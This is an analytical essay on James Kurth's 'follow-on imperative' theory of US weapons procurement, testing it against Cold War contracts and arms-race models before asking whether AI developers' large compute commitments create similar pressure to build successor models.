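# James Kurth's follow-on imperative and the domestic causes of AI racing

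## Kurth's claim that weapons makers get a new contract when an old one ends

The follow-on imperative is a thesis about why the United States government buys the weapons it does. James Kurth, an American political scientist, set it out in articles published in 1971, 1972 and 1973, and the phrase appears in the subtitle of *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (Kurth 1972). Kurth claims that Washington often orders a new aircraft or missile because a large contractor's existing order is about to run out, whether or not a foreign threat calls for the new weapon. He also claims that the new order usually goes to the same contractor, for a better version of the same kind of weapon.

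Political scientists call explanations of this sort domestic because they trace a country's arming to its own companies, armed services, legislators or voters. According to the rival action-reaction explanation, each state arms mainly in response to what its opponent builds or seems likely to build. The choice between the two matters again because AI companies and governments often cite competition with China as the reason for building more capable systems quickly.

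Kurth wanted to explain why the United States spent billions of dollars during the 1960s and 1970s on military systems that critics called poor value both then and later. In testimony to Congress in September 1977, printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977), he said the most familiar examples were the F-111 fighter-bomber and the C-5A, a very large military transport. The F-111 began in 1961 as a plan for one aircraft that several services would share, and Reece (2011), in *Development of the TFX F-111*, blames its failure on resistance from the Air Force and the Navy, among others. By 1971 the Pentagon had budgeted $1.3 billion to cover the overrun of Lockheed, the C-5A's maker, according to Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*. Officials had a military justification for each system, but Kurth doubted that either gave the most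 defense for the money and looked for other reasons for the purchases.

Normally, an armed service decides it needs a new aircraft or missile and asks companies for designs. A source selection board compares the proposals and recommends one. The winner becomes the prime contractor, the company that holds the main government contract and hires the subcontractors. It spends some years on development, designing and testing the system, and then moves to production. The system usually has only one buyer. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, dates the mutual dependence of the Pentagon and its suppliers to the 1950s, when weapons became so complex and costly that their makers could sell them to almost nobody else.

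Kurth's follow-on imperative is the claim that when a major production line is about to become free, a military service or NASA will give it a new major contract. The new product will ordinarily be structurally similar to the old one but technically better. Kurth could be right about the timing of the contract and wrong about the product, or the reverse. He called the textbook account of how the military buys weapons the official imperative. In that account, a service needs a weapon for strategic reasons, several companies bid, and the most cost-effective design wins.

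Kurth used "production line" to mean a company, or a division of one, with the plant and staff to build major aerospace systems. In the mid-1970s, six corporations each received $1 billion or more a year in military and space contracts. Kurth counted Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas as two lines each because their main divisions were in different states, and he added the smaller Vought, for a total of nine.

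### From an expiring contract to a new weapon

Everyone can see in advance when production of the current system will end, and unless something replaces it, the company will have a plant with nothing to build. An aerospace firm cannot simply cut its costs to match. According to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry, when the government terminates a contract it pays for the work in progress, but the firm's overheads continue, including the cost of keeping its design teams together. Without other business, the firm soon runs short of money or loses too many of its people.

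These worries were current when Kurth first published. By Heppenheimer's figures, aerospace employment in the United States fell from a peak of over 1.4 million in 1967 to 900,000 by the middle of 1971, and the number of production workers dropped by nearly half.

The armed services have their own reason to keep a production line open. Kurth argued that many senior officers regard a large, established line as a national resource, and the Defense Department would think it reckless to let one close. Only General Dynamics, Rockwell International and Boeing were likely to compete for a large bomber, so closing one company's line would have left the Air Force with two bidders. A contractor's managers, shareholders, bankers, engineers and workers also want the new contract.

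Six of the nine production lines were in California, Texas and New York, states with many electoral votes. Kurth saw this as reinforcing an industrial pressure that already existed.

Kurth argues that a production line gets a follow-on, rather than some other contract, because a similar product disrupts the line least and seems the most efficient choice. The same crews can build it using much of what they already know. A follow-on also suits the military organization that operates the weapon, since a bomber force that receives another bomber can remain a bomber force.

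A new aircraft usually took about three years to develop, so a production line normally received the development contract about three years before production of the old aircraft was due to end. For missiles, the lead was about two years.

### When the company itself is failing

In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) paired the follow-on imperative with a separate "bail-out" imperative, under which the government supports major contractors in financial trouble. A bail-out happens when a company is running out of money, whatever stage its contracts have reached, whereas the follow-on imperative takes effect when a contract is expiring.

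In 1965 Lockheed bid $1.95 billion for the C-5A, although even the Air Force thought $2.2 billion more realistic. According to Heppenheimer, Lockheed bid low because it would have had to shut its Georgia division without the work. Time's *Lockheed's Rough Ride with Rolls-Royce* reported that the contract covered research, development and production together, for up to 115 aircraft under a ceiling of $2.3 billion. Costs far exceeded the ceiling, and in early 1971 Lockheed agreed to absorb an extra $200 million loss.

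Lockheed had put $900 million into a civilian airliner, the L-1011 TriStar, and Rolls-Royce, the British firm making its engines, collapsed into receivership. The White House asked Congress to guarantee new bank loans. In *Statement About Legislation To Provide Emergency Loan Guarantees for Major Business Enterprises*, Nixon (1971) acknowledged that the administration had first sought a law for Lockheed alone. Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle* reported that the House approved the guarantee by 192 votes to 189. The act Congress passed was open to other large firms, but only Lockheed ever applied, according to *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*, a review by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The guarantee ended in October 1977.

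The rescue saved Lockheed but did not fill the Georgia factory the company had worried about in 1965, because Lockheed built the L-1011 at a third division, in southern California. Kurth pointed out in 1977 that the whole effort had not solved Lockheed-Georgia's problem.

### Two production lines in the 1977 table

Kurth's statement to Congress includes a table of the nine lines that gives the years each system entered development, entered production and left production. The table covers 1960 to 1977, so it is later than the articles that introduced the thesis.

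Lockheed Missiles and Space, in California, is the clearest case. In 1960 it was producing Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Development of Poseidon began in 1966, and Poseidon replaced Polaris in production in 1968. Development of Trident began in 1971, and Trident replaced Poseidon in 1977. One production line thus built three generations of submarine-launched missiles, with each new missile entering production the same year the previous one ended.

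Even here the fit is a little loose, since Trident's development began six years before Poseidon's end, rather than the two that Kurth's rule of thumb would give. Kurth told the committee that Trident matched the follow-on pattern but that a fair-minded analyst could defend it purely on grounds of national interest. He went further in the 1984 chapter, where he found that the thesis did not easily fit the decision to put multiple, separately aimed warheads on missiles, and Poseidon carried such warheads.

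General Dynamics fits Kurth's claim less neatly. Production of its B-58 bomber ended in 1962, and development of the F-111 began that year. The F-111 was in production from 1966 to 1974. Development of the F-16 fighter started in 1974 and production in 1977. A new contract arrived each time the old one ran out, but no earlier, so according to the table the production line had no major system for four years and then for three. A development contract gives engineers work, but provides much less for the people who assemble aircraft.

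The F-111 was also a different type of aircraft from the B-58 it followed. Kurth conceded that this was "superficially a less certain case" but argued that the B-58 was a small bomber and the F-111 a large fighter-bomber. In the same testimony, he said that General Dynamics had lost so much on a commercial airliner, the Convair 880, that it needed the F-111 to escape bankruptcy, so the award may have been a bail-out as much as a follow-on.

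### Fifteen of seventeen, counted again

Kurth writes that the follow-on imperative "can perhaps explain" 15 of the 17 major contracts awarded between 1960 and 1977. The two exceptions are the Apollo moon program, which went to North American (later Rockwell), and the C-15, a transport under development at Douglas.

Kurth did not score the fifteen cases by a fixed rule. A strict rule would require the same production line, the same type of product, and a new contract that began no later than a year after the old work ended. Contracts that began before the old work ended also pass, since Kurth's own timing leads one to expect them. The fairest standard for product types is Kurth's own list, which separates bombers, fighters and fighter-bombers, transports, missiles, anti-missile systems and space systems. Applying the rule to the dates in the 1977 table gives these results.

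| New contract | Production line | Old work ended | New contract began | Meets the strict rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III after Minuteman | Boeing | 1968 | 1966 | Yes |
| MX after Minuteman III | Boeing | 1977 | 1975 | Yes, but production still undecided |
| Poseidon after Polaris | Lockheed Missiles and Space | 1968 | 1966 | Yes |
| Trident after Poseidon | Lockheed Missiles and Space | 1977 | 1971 | Yes |
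| C-141 after C-130 | Lockheed-Georgia | No date | 1961 | No |
| C-5A after C-141 | Lockheed-Georgia | 1968 | 1965 | Yes |
| C-5A modification and C-141 stretch after C-5A | Lockheed-Georgia | 1974 | 1975 and 1976 | Yes for the modification, but it reworks old aircraft |
| F-14 after F-111 subcontract | Grumman | 1972 | 1969 | Yes, but from a rear fuselage to a whole aircraft |
| F-15 after F-4 | McDonnell | 1972 | 1969 | Yes |
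| F-16 after F-111 | General Dynamics | 1974 | 1974 | Yes |
| A-7 after F-8 | Vought | 1966 | 1964 | Yes |
| Spartan after Nike Zeus | Douglas | 1965 | 1965 | Yes |
| Space shuttle after Apollo | Rockwell | 1972 | 1972 | Yes |
| F-111 after B-58 | General Dynamics | 1962 | 1962 | No, different type |
| B-1 after B-70 | Rockwell | 1964 | 1970 | No, six-year gap |

Twelve of the fifteen cases fit Kurth's claim. The B-1 clearly does not, because its development began six years after work on the B-70 stopped. Kurth calls it a "delayed follow-on", but that abandons the claim that a new contract comes when the old one ends. The F-111 does not fit because it was a different type of aircraft from its predecessor.

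The C-141, which the Air Force ordered in 1961, does not fit Kurth's claim because C-130 production was not ending. Kurth gives no end date for the C-130, and a 1977 Lockheed advertisement in Air Force Magazine promoted the improved C-130s the company was then building. In 2009, the Mitchell Institute's *The Vanishing Arsenal of Airpower* predicted that the Georgia plant, which was still building a version of the C-130, would become the only American factory for military transports.

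Three of the twelve cases that pass have reservations, noted in the table. Excluding them leaves nine, a little over half of the seventeen. In six of the nine, the new system also entered production within a year of the old one's end. The gaps for the other three, the F-16, the shuttle and Spartan, were three, four and seven years.

The count has a second weakness. It matches contracts that the government awarded to earlier products, so it misses any product that ended without a similar successor. Production of Boeing's B-52, for example, stopped in 1962, and the table lists no later Boeing bomber. Boeing was by then busy with the Minuteman missile, so the case suggests that a company with enough other work can lose a product without setting off the imperative. Nine clean cases among so few companies is still a striking regularity, though it falls well short of a law.

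### What happened after 1977

Kurth also made predictions in his testimony, which are a fairer test of his claim than cases picked in hindsight. Four production lines were about to become free in 1977. President Carter had just cancelled production of Rockwell's B-1, and Boeing was finishing Minuteman III, Lockheed-Georgia its modification work, and Vought the A-7 attack aircraft. Kurth thought the space shuttle would partly compensate Rockwell and that Boeing would probably receive either the MX missile or a cruise missile. The future of the other two lines was uncertain. Kurth expected pressure to turn the C-5A into a missile launcher and to let Vought sell A-7s abroad, but he advised the government to let both lines shrink by attrition.

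Boeing beat General Dynamics for the air-launched cruise missile contract in 1980. The Reagan administration revived the B-1 the following year, and Rockwell built a hundred. Lockheed-Georgia lengthened the C-141 fleet and in 1982 received an order for fifty new C-5s. Vought won no prime contract for a new combat aircraft and turned increasingly to subcontracts, including work on sections of the B-1's fuselage.

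Three of the four production lines got major new work of a kind they already knew. But Rockwell and Lockheed-Georgia waited four or five years for theirs and got it during a general rearmament. According to Mullins, defense spending grew by 40 percent between 1980 and 1985. With that much money available, most large contractors could expect some new work. The Boeing forecast is the best of the four, and Vought is a real counterexample, though Kurth had half expected it.

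By the late 1990s, Kurth thought the pattern was fading. In his encyclopedia entry *Military-Industrial Complex*, he called it "less evident" because the government had let Grumman go out of business and other lines had shrunk greatly. He also wrote that most analysts now accepted that there was substantial evidence for the pattern during much of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s.

A recent award looks, at first sight, like another case of Kurth's pattern. In March 2025 President Trump announced that Boeing would develop the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter. Boeing's defense business had lost billions of dollars on fixed-price contracts, and its F/A-18 fighter line in St. Louis was nearing closure. Breaking Defense (2025) called the win "a major lifeline" for the site. Boeing builds there in the former McDonnell Douglas factory (Rosenberg 2023), so this is one of Kurth's original nine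 lines, the one that went from the F-4 to the F-15. The award passes the strict rule because it came about two years before F/A-18 production is due to end in 2027.

But Boeing had other work for St. Louis. Two years before the award, it told Rosenberg that it would move the roughly 1,500 people on the F/A-18 line to other programs, including a trainer, a drone and a newer version of the F-15. Breaking Defense reported before the decision that Boeing had also invested billions in new factories in the city while the Air Force was still openly questioning the future of the fighter. A company that wants a contract that badly may simply make the best offer, as Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official, told the same 1977 hearing in reply to Kurth.

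The product does not fit Kurth's claim so neatly either. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Awards Contract for Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD) Platform, F-47*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented the aircraft as a significant advance over the F-22, the service's main air superiority fighter. Lockheed Martin built the F-22, but Boeing won the F-47 contract, so the maker of an old system does not always receive its successor. According to KSL's *Trump awards Boeing much-needed win with F-47 fighter jet contract*, Lockheed had also recently lost its place in the Navy's fighter competition and faced an uncertain future in high-end fighters.

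## Whether company need, military habit or foreign threat drives arms buying

Boeing needed the F-47 contract, but it may also have offered the best design, and the Air Force had its own reasons to want a new fighter. Any of these could explain the award. Most awards in Kurth's table also have several possible explanations, because the dates of contracts do not show why officials signed them.

Buying weapons involves at least four decisions: which company gets the contract, what kind of weapon it builds, whether to buy anything new, and how much to spend on arms in total. These decisions can have different causes. A company's need for work might decide which bidder wins without changing the defense budget. A foreign threat can justify a bigger budget, but it rarely gives officials a reason to choose Boeing over Lockheed. An air force run by bomber pilots will probably want bombers, whoever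 makes them. Kurth's follow-on imperative is a claim about the first three decisions, not about total spending.

### Which company gets the contract

A company that has just built one missile should be good at building the next, so follow-on contracts would be common even if officials cared only about quality. Kurth raised this objection himself before the Joint Committee on Defense Production in 1977. He answered it with three cases in which a source selection board preferred one company on technical grounds, but higher officials gave the contract to another. Boards chose Boeing for both the F-111 and the C-5A, but the contracts went to General Dynamics and Lockheed respectively. The board for the Apollo moon program chose Martin, but North American got the contract.

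These cases are Kurth's best evidence on the choice of company, because each contract went to a different firm from the one the board's technical ranking favored. But there are only three of them. Kurth said the government had kept the boards' recommendations secret in other cases, so outsiders could not tell how often officials followed them. Apollo is not among the fifteen contracts that Kurth counted as fitting his pattern, and the F-111 was a different type of aircraft from the bomber it followed. That leaves the C-5A, which Kurth told the committee Lockheed got because it needed the contract. But Lockheed had also bid far less than the Air Force thought realistic, so the officials who overruled the board may have been influenced by the price.

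Jacques Gansler, testifying at the same hearing, accepted that contracts tended to go to companies running out of work, but he disagreed about the reason. A company with no other contracts can put all its best people on the next proposal and offer a very low price, even one that loses money at first. A company that won the last competition with a low bid cannot afford another, and its best people are busy fulfilling that contract. Contracts would therefore tend to go to firms whose work was ending even if no official wanted to rescue them.

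Gansler's and Kurth's accounts are hard to tell apart because they predict the same timing, but they imply different recommendations from the selection board. If companies that need work win by making better offers, as Gansler suggests, the board should usually recommend them, and in Kurth's three cases it did not.

Gansler gave a counterexample of his own, the Navy's LAMPS helicopter. One company had recently won another competition and already had a production line for more than 1,000 similar helicopters. Its rival Vertol might have gone out of business without the Navy's order for 300. Gansler said that, judging by history, Vertol should have won. The Pentagon instead added the 300 to the existing line, which was cheaper than setting up a new one. Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the hearing, called it a fine example but wondered how typical it was.

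Kurth conceded that Gansler's explanation would fit some contracts, but he still expected a company in need to pressure the Pentagon whether or not it had made a good offer.

Analysts had often inferred a military-industrial complex, a lasting alliance of contractors and the armed services, from the fact that the same aerospace firms topped the list of suppliers year after year. Gholz (2000) later tested this theory on Curtiss-Wright, a leading contractor that collapsed without being rescued. He wrote histories of its three independent divisions and used them to compare the theory with three other explanations. He concluded that the company's fall contradicts the military-industrial complex theory.

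According to Sapolsky and Gholz's 1999 article *The Defense Monopoly*, Curtiss-Wright was the second-biggest manufacturer in the United States in 1945, but the Air Force and the Navy grew tired of its constant demands for larger subsidies and decided that it did not deserve new prime contracts. It then finished third or fourth in every development competition it entered, and it nearly disappeared at the height of the Korean War buildup, when money was plentiful. *The Jetmakers* puts more weight on the company's own caution. Its president expected a postwar depression, saved cash and went slowly on new designs. In both accounts, the government let a huge contractor run out of work.

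However, Curtiss-Wright collapsed during the Korean War years, before Kurth's table begins in 1960. Vought, one of Kurth's nine lines, is a stronger counterexample. According to Sapolsky and Gholz, it left the military aircraft business during the well-funded Reagan years, along with Republic and Fairchild, because its designs did not satisfy the Air Force or the Navy.

Sapolsky and Gholz name Kurth as the most prominent of the theorists they think are wrong. In their view, the armed services dominated procurement during the Cold War and cared mainly about performance, so a contractor that displeased them could lose everything. Production lines became safe only after the Cold War, when there was no serious enemy and Congress could ignore military preferences at little risk and vote to protect jobs. All eight military aircraft lines open at the end of the Cold War were still open in 1999,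 as were six yards building major warships and five helicopter lines.

Kurth thought almost the reverse, that the pattern was fading by then. The two sides disagreed partly because they counted different things. Kurth pointed to the loss of companies such as Grumman, whereas Sapolsky and Gholz counted assembly lines, which often kept running under a new owner.

Legislators did save some factories. The Navy planned to build all its submarines at Electric Boat in Connecticut, but Congress made it share the work with Newport News in Virginia, and each yard built part of every submarine. Gansler had told the 1977 hearing that Congress sometimes kept production lines open for years with money the Pentagon had not asked for. Sapolsky and Gholz also expected politics to split the next big fighter contract, for the Joint Strike Fighter, about 60–40 between Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but in 2001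 the Pentagon gave all of it to Lockheed Martin.

### What kind of weapon, and whether to buy a new one

Skill can explain why Boeing builds the next bomber, but Kurth thought it was more important that skill can't explain why there should be one. By 1977 he considered bombers and anti-missile missiles obsolete, and he doubted that the country should buy new ones from any company.

Gansler's answer was military habit, which he called "cultural inertia". A service that already has tanks or bombers tends to consider another of the same kind. Habit could therefore produce similar successors without any help from contractors, so the similarity between old and new weapons in Kurth's table is weak evidence for company need. Sapolsky and Gholz give an example of how such habits can break. They credit competition among the services for how quickly the United States arrived at Polaris, the Navy's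 submarine-launched missile. Without that competition, they think, the country would have gone through more bombers and two generations of land-based missiles first. Their claim can't be tested, but the example suggests that a service's habits matter less when another service wants the same mission.

Kurth thought company need was only one of several causes of arms buying. In the 1984 chapter he sorted explanations of weapons buying into four kinds. Strategic explanations start from foreign threats, and bureaucratic ones from the interests and routines of the armed services and government departments. Democratic explanations start from voters and elected politicians, and economic ones, including the follow-on imperative, from industry. Kurth applied all four to the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations, found that no single theory explained them all, and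 advised readers to combine several. In *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, Smith similarly argues that the military faces a changing threat and a limited budget, and that it deals with powerful arms firms through a government divided into "warring tribes".

In a more ambitious article, published in 1971, Kurth had related four kinds of change in weapons to four kinds of cause. Evangelista (1989), in *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited*, lists the changes as quantitative, innovative, renovative and redistributive, and the causes as bureaucratic politics, bureaucratic process, alliances between bureaucracies and corporations, and the economic system. If the two lists match item by item, renovation, meaning a better version of an existing weapon, comes from an alliance between a service and its contractor. A follow-on contract buys this kind of improved weapon, while a wholly new kind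 of weapon would have a different cause.

Kurth found it hard to fit MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), the separately aimed warheads carried by a single missile, into his account. The follow-on imperative can explain why Boeing and Lockheed received contracts for new missiles in 1966, two years before production of the old ones ended. It doesn't explain why the new missiles carried several warheads, since a better missile with a single warhead would have kept the same factories busy. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, the idea dates from 1960 to 1964, when neither company was about to run out of missile work. Kurth concluded that strategic and bureaucratic explanations were more plausible for MIRV.

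The United States put MIRV warheads on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971, and the Soviet Union followed in 1975 and 1978. American planners were therefore not copying a Soviet weapon, but they could have been reacting to the missile defenses they expected the Soviets to build, because several warheads are harder to stop than one.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista applied Kurth's 1971 scheme to Soviet weapons decisions. *Why the Soviets Buy the Weapons They Do* (Evangelista, 1984) reviewed three books that variously explained Soviet weapons as answers to Western threats, as products of Soviet bureaucracy and industry, or as a mixture of the two. Several of these explanations fitted the SS-20, a missile for use against Europe and Asia, so the case could not show which was right. Evangelista then sorted Soviet decisions by kind of change, as Kurth had done for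 American ones, and found that the causes were "generally the opposite" of those Kurth had found. He connected this with the strength of the Soviet state and the weakness of the groups outside it.

In his later work, Evangelista described innovation as coming from the bottom up in the United States and from the top down in the Soviet Union. He traced Ronald Reagan's 1983 missile defense program mainly to physicists and weapons designers at government laboratories rather than to Reagan himself. A year before Reagan announced the program, a report for investors noted that funding for missile defense was up 57 percent and should double again.

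The Soviet comparison counts against a broader theory. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (1973), a collection edited by Steven Rosen to which Kurth contributed, describes a version of it that the sociologist C. Wright Mills had argued for. In this version, officers and weapons makers in both capitalist and socialist countries gain from continued conflict, so the hawks on each side help those on the other. Officers and weapons makers on both sides may well have wanted the Cold War to go on. But if Evangelista is right, they did not have the same power over what their governments bought, and a pattern found in American procurement need not hold in a country with a stronger state.

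### How much to spend in total

Foreign threat should matter most to the total amount of arms a country buys. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, gave the standard argument in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967 (McNamara 1967). He explained that the United States deterred a nuclear attack by being able to absorb a surprise strike and still destroy the attacker. Its planners could not be sure what the Soviets had or intended, so they had to assume the worst plausible case. By his figures, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Much of the excess over 400 was insurance against a first strike and bad information.

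Soviet planners faced the same uncertainty. McNamara said that what either side did, or could realistically do, would therefore "trigger reactions on the other side" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014). He also admitted that the United States would have needed a smaller force if it had known Soviet plans more accurately (quoted in American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*).

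McNamara blamed the rivalry, but in the same speech he also gave a domestic explanation. He complained of "a kind of mad momentum" in nuclear weapons, in which pressure builds from many directions to buy far more of a system than is prudent once it works well. He also announced his support for a limited missile defense, ostensibly against China, although much of his argument was against building one. In a 1972 essay, Morton Halperin attributed that decision to bureaucratic and domestic politics.

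The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the action-reaction explanation in two 1974 articles, calling it a "portentous tautology". The criticism is understandable, because if a state may react to anything its rival could realistically do, almost any purchase counts as a reaction and no evidence could show otherwise. Wohlstetter also used figures to support his case. Gregory Jones, who prepared many of his charts, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) that the total number of American strategic nuclear weapons had been falling, which would be unexpected in an arms race.

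Paul S. Warnke replied in the same exchange that Wohlstetter had picked convenient measures. The United States was far ahead in warheads on ballistic missiles because it had begun to deploy MIRVs. The Johnson and Nixon administrations had also regularly overestimated Soviet missile accuracy and multiple-warhead systems, and McNamara's argument depends on such overestimates. The falling total therefore does not rule out an arms race, since a country can race to improve its weapons while its stockpile shrinks.

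Wohlstetter's admirers have sometimes drawn a different conclusion from his work. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, credits him with proving that the United States did not start the race, but two countries can react strongly to each other whoever moved first. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, disliked the term "arms race" but still described each superpower as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programs. This is compatible with the later claim in War on the Rocks that the best-informed Cold War studies found no tight link between one side's actions and the other's, because the response could be real but slow, partial or based on a forecast that proved wrong.

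### Telling reaction from domestic push

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war, had already put both explanations into one equation:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is a country's own arms, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. The number k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival, and a measures the burden of cost, which grows as the country arms. The last term, g, is a push that does not depend on the rival's arms, such as pressure from companies or the armed services. Richardson thought of it as grievance, so a high g could also mean steady hostility.

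Arms stop growing when dx/dt is zero. For two identical countries, x and y are then equal, so x = g/(a − k). Suppose a is 0.5. If k is 0.3 and g is 10, each country settles at 10/0.2, or 50. If k is 0 and g is 25, each settles at 25/0.5, which is also 50. Reaction supplies 60 percent of the upward pressure in the first pair of countries and none in the second, but an observer could not tell the pairs apart by counting weapons.

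The difference appears if something holds the rival's arms down.

| Rival's arms | Country that reacts (k = 0.3, g = 10) | Country with domestic push only (k = 0, g = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 44 | 50 |
| 0 | 20 | 50 |

Watching how a country responds when its rival holds back is therefore more informative than comparing stockpiles, provided that one waits long enough. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, remarked that the Soviets built up whether the Americans built up or slowed down. A country that ignored its rival would do that, but so would one that reacted and had started out behind, at least for a while. With k at 0.3, a country that has 30 and faces a rival frozen at 40 will keep building until it reaches 44.

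The collapse of the Soviet Union came closer to the case in the last row of the table. According to the Independent Institute, American defense spending averaged $281 billion a year (in 1999 dollars) during the calmer stretches of the Cold War, 1955–1965 and 1974–1980, and $278 billion from 1995 to 2000. If the United States had been arming mostly in reaction to the Soviet Union, its spending should have fallen well below the earlier level.

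The comparison is rough because defense spending includes salaries and operations as well as weapons, and the United States still had other enemies and allies to consider. The same figures also clearly reflect foreign conflict, in three temporary surges above the usual level. The defense industry shrank after the last surge, and more than a million contractor employees lost their jobs after 1986, according to Sapolsky and Gholz. Even so, by the late 1990s contractors had 400,000 more people on defense work than in 1976, when the Soviet Union still existed.

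## Whether AI companies are under similar pressure to build the next model

The United States kept spending heavily on defense after the Soviet Union collapsed, so much of the push to arm probably came from inside the country. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, may have an internal push of their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. Kurth's follow-on imperative started from the cost of an idle factory. A similar pressure would drive AI development if four things were true:

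1. AI developers carry large costs that continue when a model is finished.
2. They can meet those costs only by building a more capable successor.
3. Someone with money will keep them going.
4. They would therefore build the successor even if neither customers nor rivals required it.

### Costs that outlast a model

Training a model takes vast amounts of computing capacity, or compute, which developers reserve years ahead through long-term contracts to buy or build it. Developers must pay for these compute commitments whether or not a new model succeeds. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

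Anthropic's own total is higher because it covers all the company's purchase and lease obligations. In November 2026, shortly before its initial public offering, Anthropic put these obligations at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Some of the commitments are firmer than others, and Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the computers. But Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity, so if a data center is delayed, the payments for it are too.

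Anthropic sold $16.8 billion of services in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate it would sell about $67 billion a year, but its computing obligations through 2030 average about $106 billion a year. Without higher sales, Anthropic could not pay for its computers even if it had no other expenses. It acknowledged in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

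AI developers have large continuing costs, as Kurth's contractors did. But an aerospace contract stops bringing in money when the last aircraft leaves the factory, whereas an AI developer only starts earning money from a model once it is finished. The closest equivalent to an expiring contract is when a rival releases a better model and customers begin to leave.

The costs also have a different origin. A contractor's empty factory was left over from an old order, but Anthropic signed for much of its capacity because it expected to grow. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company had to arrange capacity years before knowing how much revenue it would bring in. He said it planned around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. The commitments therefore result partly from the plan to build better models,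 but once signed, they make that plan much harder to abandon.

### Whether existing models could pay the bills

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion from sales in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That left about $4 billion before salaries and other expenses.

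Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in nearly seven dollars of sales. If it had stopped all research and used its research computers to serve customers instead, they would have broken even at one dollar of sales per dollar spent, about 15 percent of that return. Suddenly offering several times as much capacity would have lowered prices, but prices could have fallen a lot before the computers lost money.

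At least some of the extra capacity seems to have customers. In its filing, quoted by the economist Li Gan in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or to customers, and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. OpenAI was short of capacity too. Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because its new model, Astra, was using so much compute.

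However, Anthropic warned that if its needs change, it might be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them. Gan suggests that computers built for training could become a burden in this way once training ends. The obligations are also set to grow well beyond the 2026 level, and a company with an old model would have to find customers for all of that capacity while rivals offered better models.

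The most important figure here is how fast a model loses revenue in that situation, but there is little good public evidence on it. The closest case is Anthropic's third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks its models had fallen behind in practical quality, partly because users disliked several releases and Astra was impressive. He also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. This difficult period slowed Anthropic's growth, but its sales still rose 45 percent in three months, after more than doubling in the previous quarter.

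One weak quarter is little evidence of what would happen if a company never replaced its model. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* described users switching back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, before the accounts were public, PitchBook (2026) estimated that existing customers were spending 140 percent of what they had spent earlier. But many of them had presumably moved to newer Anthropic models, so the estimate shows loyalty to the company rather than to any one model.

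Revenue from existing models could probably cover an AI company's current costs for a while, and perhaps for much longer if nobody released anything better. Companies need a successor because their costs continue while rivals release better models. Kurth's contractors, by contrast, got no more money from a completed order for bombers, whatever other companies did.

### Who would keep a developer going

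The contractors Kurth studied depended on one main buyer, whereas AI developers sell to businesses and consumers and raise money from investors. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) contrasts AI with other military technologies because private industry pays for most AI development and does so for civilian uses.

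Private money has been plentiful. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that even before the sale, the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But investors will pay only while they expect a return. The generals in Kurth's account thought a production line was worth keeping as a national resource, but shareholders have no reason to see a money-losing developer that way.

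The cloud companies, which own many of the data centers, have more reason to be patient. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and also rent computers to it, so if it failed, they would lose both an investment and a customer. But they could rent the same computers to another developer, while a half-built airliner is harder to reuse.

In November 2025, American officials and executives argued over the possibility of a government rescue for a leading AI developer, though no government has yet had to decide on one. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity firms and perhaps the federal government would help finance its computing. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make loans cheaper because taxpayers would cover some of the lenders' risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put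 the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its sales were running at around $20 billion a year.

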